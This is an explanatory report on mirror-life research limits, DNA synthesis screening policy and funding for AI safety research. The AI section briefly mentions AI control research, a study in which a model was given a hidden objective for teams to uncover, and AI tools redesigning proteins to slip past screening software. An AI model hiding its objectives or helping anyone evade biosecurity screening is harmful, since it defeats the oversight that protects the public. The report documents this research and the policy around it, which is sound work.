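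In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called in *Mirror Life* for a global forum to define "red lines". UNESCO's bioethics committee had mentioned the risks in a 2025 report, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, a paper on detecting mirror organisms. Ornes reports that UNESCO has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. These recommendations do not bind any government. Some funders now attach conditions to their grants, but no country appears to have passed a law specifically against making a mirror organism.

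### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone in the debate wants work on mirror molecules to continue. The body's enzymes do not easily break them down, so a mirror drug could last longer, and the immune system is less likely to react to it. Imperiale and Casadevall write that mirror molecules could also be used in sensors that detect pathogens in the environment. They conclude that mirror molecules are worth pursuing but mirror organisms currently are not.

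The hardest case is the ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins in a cell. Natural ribosomes cannot build mirror proteins, so chemists have to synthesise them, which is difficult on a large scale. A mirror ribosome could make them more efficiently, but it would also be a critical part of a mirror cell. Adamala would draw the line at making one, because she thinks getting from there to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, would develop the ribosome for its medical uses. He sees what Ornes calls a "foundational gap" between a mirror ribosome and a living organism.

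The *Science* article proposed a later stopping point, at the complete genome or set of proteins. A later line allows more useful research but leaves anyone who crosses it fewer steps from a finished cell. Adamala and colleagues wanted several expensive, slow and scientifically difficult steps to remain after the line. By that standard, a ban on only the finished cell would be too weak.

The benefits lost by drawing the line earlier, at mirror ribosomes, depend on what chemists can make without them. WHO expects advances in chemical synthesis to meet medical needs. The British panel was less optimistic, and said that chemists cannot yet produce some promising mirror components at scale. If the panel is right, a ban on mirror ribosomes would hold back some medicines today. Funding better chemical synthesis would reduce that loss, so it is a good investment for a funder that wants the ban to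 last.

The panel also suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA that laboratories may make. Short strands are enough for many potential drugs, while a genome needs very long ones. Inspectors could measure a strand more easily than they could judge a scientist's intentions, so a length limit would avoid some of the problems with wording that American gain-of-function policy has had. But it would obstruct research on storing data in mirror DNA, which uses long sequences.

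### Doubts about the danger

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would survive poorly, because most of the sugars and amino acids around them would have the wrong handedness. Adamala and colleagues reply that common bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, that these are plentiful enough in many environments and inside possible hosts, and that freedom from predators might make up for a poorer diet.

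The immune argument is also open to challenge. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that the anthrax bacterium has a capsule made of a mirror-form amino acid, and that a vaccine based on that material produced antibodies. They infer that mammals would have some defence against mirror organisms, but probably not the part of the immune response that depends on cutting up proteins. The British panel said that a mirror bacterium's reversed handedness might prevent it from invading cells or doing other harm, but did not know how far this would offset its ability to escape the immune system.

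Esvelt says that nobody has seriously challenged the hypothesis that mirror life could wipe out everything. This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it seems, because sceptics have no mirror bacterium to test, and making one would create the danger in question. Researchers can still expose immune cells to mirror molecules, which both Adamala and colleagues and some of their critics support.

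The expected benefits of mirror bacteria are small enough that even an unlikely catastrophe could justify not creating them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they would save drug makers $20 billion compared with chemical synthesis, but that an escape would kill 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. If each life is valued at $1 million, the loss would be $80 trillion, so creating the bacteria would be worthwhile only if the chance of such an escape were below 1 in 4,000. Sceptics who think a disaster very unlikely could still be unable to promise that the chance is that low.

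The same reasoning gives much less support to a ban on early research. A mirror ribosome cannot reproduce by itself, and it might bring considerable medical benefits. Zhu considers mirror organisms "far beyond the reach of present-day science" and thinks it premature to call for a broad moratorium on early-stage work. Critics like him have their strongest case here, because restrictions on early research would sacrifice the most benefits and the danger is several steps away.

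### What donors could and could not do

Open Philanthropy could pay for someone to examine a neglected danger without waiting for voters or a government department to take an interest. The NSF, by contrast, was asking scientists which exciting projects to support. The 1992 letter had contained the main idea, but it came with no money for anyone to spend years checking it. It also helped that by 2019 the underlying technology had advanced enough for experts to take the question seriously.

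The field was unusually easy to slow down because it was small, the work needed large grants, and no company had a product or workforce to defend. The predicted danger came from the technology's defining feature, its reversed handedness, so people could foresee it before the stage at which Collingridge expected control to become difficult. Adamala told reporters that almost everyone who had been interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to. BBC Science Focus reports that no research group is known to be working towards a mirror organism.

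The funders' refusals probably contributed little to this. The scientists had mostly changed their minds already, and a refusal has no effect until somebody applies for the money. So far philanthropy has achieved more by paying for the assessment than by withholding grants. Refusals may matter more later, when a new generation of researchers wants to create mirror life.

Donors cannot stop a government, a company or a billionaire from funding the work. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a future drug company that announces it will build mirror life and asks the public to trust its containment. The UN advisers expect continued progress to lower the cost and let more people attempt it. As in the example of the 20 laboratories, each additional group makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead.

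A group trying to create mirror life without foundation money would still need mirror-image building blocks. Adamala and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider monitoring purchases of the components of mirror DNA and RNA, because this could reveal such a project.

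## DNA synthesis screening: a voluntary safeguard moves towards law

Some companies that sell synthetic DNA, including several of the largest, check their orders for signs of misuse. Five companies agreed on a common procedure in 2009, when no law required it, and several governments are now trying to make screening compulsory.

A biologist who needs a gene usually orders it online. She sends the sequence to a company, which builds the DNA from chemicals and ships it to her. A gene takes about a week to arrive and shorter pieces can take a day, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), a report from the American research consortium EBRC. Scientists use this DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests, crops and industrial enzymes.

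Someone could also use synthetic DNA to build a virus. In 2002 scientists made the poliovirus genome from scratch for $300,000. The materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay written by staff of Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder of biosecurity, for the American think tank IFP. A piece of a pathogen's DNA is generally harmless by itself, and turning it into anything dangerous takes skill. But nearly every way of engineering a pandemic virus requires synthetic DNA, and only about 200 companies worldwide make it in gene-length pieces. Governments can supervise those companies more easily than all their customers, just as the United States found it easier to regulate payment-card companies than online gamblers.

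Screening is what Sandbrink and colleagues call a safety technology, and only the supplier can apply it. Sentinel's staff see screening as a way to gain time for defences such as vaccines and protective equipment, which take years to reach billions of people.

### How screening works

Suppliers check both the sequence and the customer, as RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) explains. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", such as genes for toxins or genes that help a pathogen cause disease. The supplier also confirms the customer's identity and employer, checks lists of restricted buyers for their name, and considers whether the order fits a plausible scientific purpose.

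Most orders pass through the screening software without delay. If it finds a match, an employee examines the order and may ask the customer to explain it before the company fills, changes or refuses it. Vaccine developers also need pathogen genes, so a match isn't proof of bad intent. Companies mostly keep their own databases, so one may question an order that another would fill.

### Why companies bound themselves

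In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and received it at a London flat. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) credits the episode with drawing attention to the problem. In November 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed to screen every customer and the complete sequence of every gene order. Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009) gives their aim as supporting government efforts to prevent misuse. ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* quotes a lawyer at one of the five, who said that they had consulted the FBI and other agencies for more than three years. The US health department published its own screening guidance in 2010, but only as a recommendation.

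The companies probably had commercial reasons as well. An attack with synthetic DNA would have damaged the whole industry, and companies with a working protocol could expect more influence over any later rules. Acting together also meant that each founding company's largest competitors took on the same costs.

The protocol places some limits on members. Diggans and Leproust (2019), in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, write that members supply genes from regulated pathogens only to recognised laboratories doing legitimate research, and that they have agreed not to make any sequence whose closest match is the smallpox virus. Diggans and Leproust both worked for Twist Bioscience, a member company. Members also alert one another to orders that cause serious concern, which makes it harder for a customer turned down by one member to buy from another.

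### How much of the market screens

In 2009, the five founders claimed to have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. A later announcement, published by SynBioBeta, says the consortium "has grown to represent" approximately 80%, the same share its founders had claimed. RAND reports that the figure is widely cited but unverified. A firmer estimate is that five large companies, all consortium members, earn 45–50% of the world's gene synthesis revenue.

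Screening looks much less widespread when measured by the number of companies instead of by sales. A list of 1,000 suppliers in 81 countries, cited by RAND, identifies 69 that screen and 16 that do not. Outsiders know little about the practices of the rest. Both measures can be accurate, because a few large companies make much of the DNA, but a person with bad intentions could order from a small one.

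Sentinel's staff argue that a single careless supplier would not make everyone else's screening pointless. They compare screening to a hidden radio tracker that American car owners began to install in the 1980s. Car theft fell sharply in cities where the tracker was on sale, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars would lead the police to them.

A simplified version of this argument fits in one formula. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen, e the share of dangerous orders that those suppliers catch, and q the chance that a refused buyer gives up or the police intervene. If the buyer picks suppliers at random and keeps trying until one of these things happens, the chance of eventual success is

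P = (1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − q))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that e is 0.9 and q is 0.5. Raising coverage from nothing to 20% lowers the chance of success only from 100% to 90%, but raising it from 60% to 80% lowers it from 63% to 44%. The later gains are larger because a buyer who has to try repeatedly risks discovery each time. In Sentinel's more detailed model, too, patchy screening brings little benefit, and the benefit grows rapidly once coverage passes 50–60%. Its staff therefore aim for more than 80% of companies to be screening by 2030, and doubt that voluntary adoption can achieve this.

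The formula also shows that the effect of screening depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. If q is zero, the buyer eventually succeeds unless coverage is perfect, and screening only causes delay. Suppliers therefore have to report suspicious orders to someone who will investigate them. The companies RAND interviewed did not know what authorities had done with their reports.

### The cost of being careful

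Free software can now check a sequence at little cost. Checking a customer takes more work, because someone may have to look up the customer's publications and employer. In a study cited by IFP, this cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, which was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so a manual check on a new customer adds 7% to 20% to the cost of a first order. The percentage is lower for regular customers the supplier has already checked.

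Diggans and Leproust pointed out in 2019 that the relatively fixed cost of screening was becoming a larger part of the price as DNA got cheaper. They also noted that companies with thin margins or few orders had a strong incentive not to screen.

Suppose, with invented production costs, that two companies can each make a gene for $100, and one spends another $14 screening each order. Its costs are 14% higher than its rival's. If better machinery cuts the production cost to $40, the same screening makes its costs 35% higher. The rival can charge $50 and earn $10 on each order, but the company that screens would lose $4 at that price. If screening cost $1.18 per order, it would still earn almost $9. The company that screens may also lose customers who are in a hurry, because manual review can delay delivery.

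A supplier that screens orders pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never buy its products. No one is known to have built a bioweapon from synthetic DNA, so many suppliers regard the risk as small. Responsible DNA suppliers have asked governments for rules that also bind their competitors, as DuPont did before the Montreal Protocol.

### Free tools and a shared repair

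Philanthropists have tried to reduce the disadvantage by paying for tools that any supplier can use. SecureDNA, a non-profit that Kevin Esvelt helped found, offers free screening. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, maintains an open-source screening program. Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel announced in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that they had hired Tessa Alexanian, who had spent several years building that program, to lead their DNA security work.

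Donors have also helped to decide what the software should look for. Without a detailed list of dangerous sequences, a supplier has to choose between annoying legitimate customers with false alarms and letting doubtful orders through. Industry and advisory bodies had asked governments for one for nearly two decades without getting it. In 2024 suppliers, software makers and scientists used philanthropic money to form the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium. It has since classified more than 1.1 million sequences, and its industry members now pay part of the cost.

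Making screening tools free doesn't oblige companies to use them, and the field is still small. IFP counted fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on DNA synthesis security.

Shared institutions proved useful in handling a flaw in screening software. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening programs missed them. They had privately warned software makers, suppliers and officials well before publishing, as security researchers do when they find a software flaw. The software makers worked with them on a fix, which suppliers began using before the study appeared in *Science*. The researchers withheld the most sensitive data, and IBBIS decides who may see it.

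The flaw may also have been less useful to an attacker than it first appeared. In laboratory tests on a few harmless proteins, redesigned versions did not reliably keep their function. But the repair applied to only one generation of software. Monrad and colleagues warn that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further updates, so somebody will have to keep paying for those updates.

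### Conditions on research grants

The United States first used its research budget to influence suppliers in April 2024. According to ASPR, a federal health agency, the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required scientists with federal life science grants to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from companies that screened. The condition applied to customers, but it gave suppliers a commercial reason to screen. In the example above, the careful company could now charge $55 to any laboratory with such a grant, because its cheaper rival could no longer sell to those laboratories.

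The effect reached other countries. A German supplier told Sentinel's staff that it had begun using a premium screening tool because customers wanted to remain eligible for American grants. A condition on purchases can raise standards abroad if foreign companies want American customers, whereas conditions on gain-of-function research may push risky work to other countries.

The framework's main weakness was that suppliers only had to declare that they screened. In later tests, independent researchers found that some companies that made this declaration did not screen well enough. In May 2025 President Trump told officials, in an order on biological research, to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. Until then, universities had a framework that the government had already said it would change.

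Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory for measurement and standards, will set the screening standards, verify the screening services that suppliers use, and test those services by trying to get dangerous orders past them. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the American non-profit NTI, suppliers must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Buyers who break the rules face penalties like those in the July policy on gain-of-function research, and one scientist's violation can count against their whole institution.

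The rules come into force in stages and apply fully from October 2027. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Science* news story. But he doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Esvelt also welcomed the policy, but he found some important wording vague and expects university biosafety officers to have a great deal of extra work.

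Using grants in this way also means telling buyers which suppliers they may use. The health department will therefore publish a list of those that qualify, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. But the tracker argument depends on potential criminals not knowing which suppliers screen, and IFP had advised against public lists for this reason. A law that bound every supplier would largely remove the conflict, because buyers would no longer need a list.

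The larger gap is that the policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that sell to both covered and uncovered customers may screen everyone, since that could be simpler than running two systems, but they don't have to. Suppliers with only private customers have little more reason to screen than they had before the policy.

### Bills and proposals

Bills in the US Congress would close this gap. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January 2026 with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative think tank AEI, adds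 that the requirement would cover everyone who sells to American customers and that companies would face audits and test attacks. The House of Representatives has its own bipartisan bill. Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026, when NTI urged the sponsors to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The proposal would require screening and reporting for high-risk products and benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The Commission argues that missing or conflicting national rules "fail to offer a level playing field to competitors". The Act was still a proposal in August 2026, according to CFG's *Emerging biotech atlas part two*.

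The British government published voluntary guidance in October 2024. By August 2026 ministers were considering legislation, and one option was to amend existing laws to make suppliers establish that their customers were legitimate, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). New Zealand's parliament has been considering a gene technology bill that would make screening compulsory. The strongest measure in any of these places in late 2026 was therefore still a condition on American research money.

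RAND compared three ways of expanding screening in the European Union, each using a different lever. It estimated annual net benefits of €193 million from a voluntary code, €1.1 billion from conditions on EU research grants, and €4.6 billion from a law covering everyone. The law's estimated benefit is largest partly because benefits rise faster than coverage, as in the formula above.

The ranking is more reliable than the amounts, which depend on guesses about rare disasters and how attackers behave. RAND adapted its model from a British study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, so the British finding that compulsory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent is not independent support. Sentinel, which campaigns for screening, helped fund RAND's work.

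### The industry's objections

Large American suppliers support legislation that covers the whole US market. In June 2026, leaders of DNA companies and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening and record-keeping, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Suppliers' reservations about a law mostly concern penalties for breaking a vague standard, false alarms that delay customers, and paperwork that falls hardest on small firms.

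Large companies might support a screening law that doesn't serve the public. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks, meaning that an industry or its leading firms might shape the rules for their own benefit. If a compliance programme cost $200,000 a year, it would add 40 cents to each order at a company with 500,000 annual orders, but $40 at a company with 5,000. A law meant to stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones could therefore also protect large companies from small ones. Free software and shared customer checks would reduce this effect, so tools funded by philanthropy remain useful after screening becomes compulsory.

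RAND estimates a net benefit of €4.6 billion and a return of €6 for each €1 spent, which together imply that a European law could cost roughly €0.9 billion a year, about as much as the EU's entire market for synthetic DNA is worth. That total includes the cost of legitimate research that people delay, abandon or move abroad, as well as suppliers' own expenses. It also assumes that resolving each flagged order costs €100, which RAND considers high. Cheaper checks would lower the total, but a badly designed law could still cost researchers more than it costs suppliers.

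Relocation is a more serious objection for exports than for domestic sales. A law that covers every company selling to American customers would treat foreign and domestic suppliers alike. But NTI also wants American companies to screen their foreign customers, for whom they would compete with suppliers that may face no such rule. About a third of the world's gene-length suppliers are in China. Leading Chinese companies have improved their biosecurity, and Hopkins suggests that access to the American market may spread screening further without a treaty. RAND thinks large-scale relocation is unlikely because synthetic DNA is a small part of most research budgets.

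Companies have had since 2009 to adopt voluntary screening, and those that did still compete with others that don't bear its cost. This is a strong case for a general law, provided that the government first publishes a clear standard and pays NIST to test against it. Gronvall agrees that screening is necessary but calls it only one of many tools, and she would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. A law would also need to allow for changes in the technology. The American policy requires a review at least every four years, while NTI would have the Commerce Department revisit binding rules every two years. Monrad and colleagues say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being effective, and a private funder can make that change much faster than a legislature can repeal a law.

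## AI safety research: public and philanthropic funding

AI safety research aims to make AI models less likely to cause harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers intend. The rest includes testing what models can do, working out how they compute their answers, and limiting the damage if they misbehave. Mostly, only the companies that build or run a model can put the results into use, just as DNA screening depends on DNA suppliers. Those suppliers already had a screening method that worked reasonably well and mainly needed a reason to pay for it. Nobody yet has a reliable way to align frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the research to find one needs funding.

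### Why companies do too little

Myers points out in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019) that firms can rarely capture the full value of a scientific discovery. They therefore do less basic research than society would like, and governments pay for most of it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout applies this argument to AI safety research. The results of this research are mostly ideas and algorithms, which rivals can copy, and the company that develops them has to pay the full cost up front.

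Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety method costs $50 million to develop. It would save each of five AI companies $20 million in accidents and spare the public $400 million in harm. The method is worth $500 million in all, but a company that develops it alone loses $30 million. If the five companies split the cost, each would gain $10 million, though each would gain more by letting the other four pay.

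Competition makes this worse. Many AI companies are losing money while they compete for customers, and Trout thinks their managers worry more about falling behind than about a rare catastrophe. An accident at one company would also hurt the whole industry's reputation, so careful companies would share the harm caused by a careless one.

The argument applies less to safety research that improves companies' products, since they already have good reason to do it. Trout expects the shortage to be in exploratory work, such as finding ways to build systems that can be mathematically proved safe. In a survey Trout cites, 70% of the machine learning experts questioned said safety research should have more or much more priority. When the question included biased AI as an example of a safety problem, the total stayed the same but fewer people chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks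 are the neglected part. That reads a lot into a change of wording, but the survey is decent evidence that people in the field see a general shortage of safety research.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, suggests requiring developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a single insurer, which would then have a reason to fund safety research for the whole industry. But an insurer would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI unrelated to its customers' existing products. Trout considers public grants essential for exploratory research.

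### What companies published

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and assigned each to the kind of research it fitted best:

| Kind of research | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better training from human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (tracing how a model computes its answers) | 19 |
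| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design (for example, through formal proofs) | 2 |
| Unlearning (making a model worse at dangerous tasks) | 2 |
| Model organisms (models deliberately given a fault, for study) | 1 |
| Safety of many AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do) | 0 |

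The first four kinds make up 69 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each kind would give a company a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation, or a more useful product. Training from human feedback benefits companies in these ways because it makes a chatbot less offensive and more helpful. They expected companies to have little reason to expand three neglected areas (model organisms, interacting systems and safety by design) and suggested that progress there might be slow without outside money.

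AI control is the clearest case of outsiders filling a gap. The three companies had published nothing on it, while Redwood Research, a non-profit that relies on philanthropy, had helped to found the field. Trout traces the field's beginnings to work led by Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

The count is a limited guide to what companies fund. A paper can cost a few thousand dollars or several million, and companies keep some safety work private because publishing it would help competitors or people trying to defeat the safeguards. The count is also more than two years old, and no comparable one seems to exist for the period since. At least one gap has narrowed. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. This was research on a model organism, which the company supposedly had little reason to do.

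### Public money

Britain has the most visible public programme. In November 2023 it set up the AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, to test advanced models and study their risks. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and that ten other countries have created similar bodies. In October 2026 the government allocated the institute another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (EconoTimes, 2026).

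The institute also leads the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. It began with more than £15 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025), and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. The first round supported about 60 projects in eight countries, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million that averaged about £450,000. It also offered some researchers computing power.

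In February the government said a second round would open in the summer. The fund's website, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to make other academic grants.

ARIA, a public agency that funds speculative research, launched a second British programme, Safeguarded AI, in 2024 with £59 million. The original plan was to build a mathematical model of the setting in which an AI system would work, such as an electricity grid, and specify what counts as safe there. The system could then act only if software had checked a proof that its actions would meet that specification. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams that specialise in formal verification (proving that software does what its specification requires) and in the social side of introducing such systems. The programme is a form of safety by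 design, one of the areas that Delaney and colleagues expected companies not to work on.

Other governments have committed less to this kind of research. In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. In the United States, the National Science Foundation began a $20 million programme on safe machine learning in 2023, but part of the money came from Open Philanthropy. Congress gave the American counterpart of the British institute up to $10 million for 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. That year, the European Union's AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help in assessing risks from advanced models, which is closer to buying regulators a service than to funding science.

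### Philanthropic money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the dominant private funder of AI safety research. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, provide most of its money. Since 2014 it has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes, which include global health and animal welfare as well as AI (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

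Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety have recently become much larger. In July 2026 it committed $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit launched a month earlier to work on alignment. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling this the funder's biggest grant for technical AI safety. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. Coefficient Giving took six weeks to decide on the grant. It has also given Redwood Research $36 million, and its *Project Tailwind* invites people to found more large safety projects.

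Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, works on a smaller scale. In 2025 it announced a $10 million programme on the science of AI safety. It also supports the Alignment Project.

The AI companies' own wealth could far exceed all of this funding. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, said in October 2025 that it would spend $25 billion on curing diseases and making society resilient to AI, but did not say how much would go to safety research. Anthropic has given about 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion in late November 2026, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The company also matches its employees' gifts of shares, in some cases three to one. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the price when the company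 went public.

Little of this money is available yet. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money or when. Most employees cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for making grants. The amounts also change with the share price. Canelakes calculates that Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledges, lost about $12 billion in value between a Thursday and the following Monday.

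### How the sums compare

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026. If it spent that money evenly over a year, it would spend as much as Resolution's whole grant in about 17 hours. Resolution's grant, Redwood's grant, the Alignment Project and the new money for the AI Security Institute total roughly $390 million, or about 0.5% of what Anthropic raised.

The comparison is rough, since Anthropic will not spend all the proceeds in one year and most of the safety money will also last longer than that. It leaves out what companies themselves spend on safety, and it exaggerates outside funders' disadvantage, because a good deal of safety research does not need the giant training runs that consume much of a developer's budget. Resolution says it will do no such runs. But the gap is wide enough that outside funders cannot match companies' spending and have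 to choose work that companies would not do.

New donors could quickly narrow the funding gap. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates at least $37 billion in a blog post reported by Pollard. Both figures are projections of what people intend to give. If 1% of that money went to safety research, it would supply about $390 million more a year. Spending it would require finding people able to do the work, and Kumar Garg, who runs the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that spending such sums is hard.

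### How far money moves researchers

If academic research follows money "perhaps too readily", as Sandberg remarked, a funder could more easily build up a small field. The economist Kyle Myers tested a similar claim at NIH, the US funder of medical research. NIH commonly funds projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also sets aside $2–3 million at a time for narrow topics, such as childhood brain tumours.

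Myers first asked whether the winners of these competitions did research they would not have done otherwise. Winners probably had better proposals than losers, so he compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH had chosen, but both effects faded after four to five years.

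He then estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. For each competition, he knew how much money was on offer, how similar the topic was to each scientist's earlier work, and who applied. By comparing how much larger sums increased applications with how much less familiar topics reduced them, he could calculate the extra money needed to make up for a given difference in topic. To change their research by 30%, which is common in the data, scientists would need to expect about $4 million, which is more than any of NIH's usual grants.

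Similarity mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) describes the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity as roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. An early draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that even a "qualitatively small difference" in direction would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

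*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) suggests that funders should expect to pay heavily to get established scientists to change research direction, but that targeted grants may still be worth the money. The grants it studied attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

These prices are discouraging if they apply directly to AI safety. At $4 million per scientist, Resolution's entire $160 million would move 40 established scientists by 30%. The average Alignment Project grant is about a seventh of that $4 million, so the grants will probably go mostly to people who already work on something close to alignment. Some applicants may also describe their existing research in new words, as a participant at the Nevada workshop on gain-of-function rules expected virologists to do.

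The price of getting researchers to change subject may be lower in AI. A biomedical scientist who changes subject may need new equipment, new staff and years of training, while a machine learning researcher who moves from making models more capable to making them safer keeps most of the same tools. Students should be cheaper still to attract because they have not specialised yet. Sandberg may therefore be right about fields even if Myers is right about individuals, since a field can shift towards funded topics by recruiting newcomers even if hardly any established scientist changes topic.

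Safety funders are at a disadvantage on pay, however. Unlike NIH, which competes mainly with other funders of academic science, they compete with companies that can offer equity. The AI Security Institute pays less than the private sector, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has attracted strong technical staff anyway. Resolution promises salaries well above academic and non-profit levels but will not match the equity that frontier companies offer.

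The fading of the effect may matter more than the price. If researchers drift back to their old subjects within five years, a funder who offers one large round and then stops will have paid for only a few years of papers. American stem cell research recovered from its funding restrictions in about the same time, so scientists seem to return to their preferred subjects whether a government pushes them towards a topic or away from it. A government that wants a lasting field would do better to offer smaller sums that it can promise to repeat, so the uncertainty over the Alignment Project's second round is a weakness. Myers also notes that hardly any funders offer grants for changing research direction without requiring immediate results.

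Resolution plans to spend part of its grant on having AI models do some of the reasoning, which it hopes will reduce the need for scientists to change fields. It argues that frontier AI can now make real progress on theoretical questions. If this works, the amount of safety research will depend less on how many scientists are willing to switch and more on how much compute a funder can afford.

### Spillover into capabilities

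Safety research can also make models more capable, and so hasten the hazard along with the protection. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, partly as a way to give AI goals that are hard to write as a formula.

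It also made language models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those of its predecessor GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Later that year OpenAI used the method to build ChatGPT, whose success drew a great deal of investment into the industry. Delaney and colleagues conclude that no clear boundary separates safety research from capability research.

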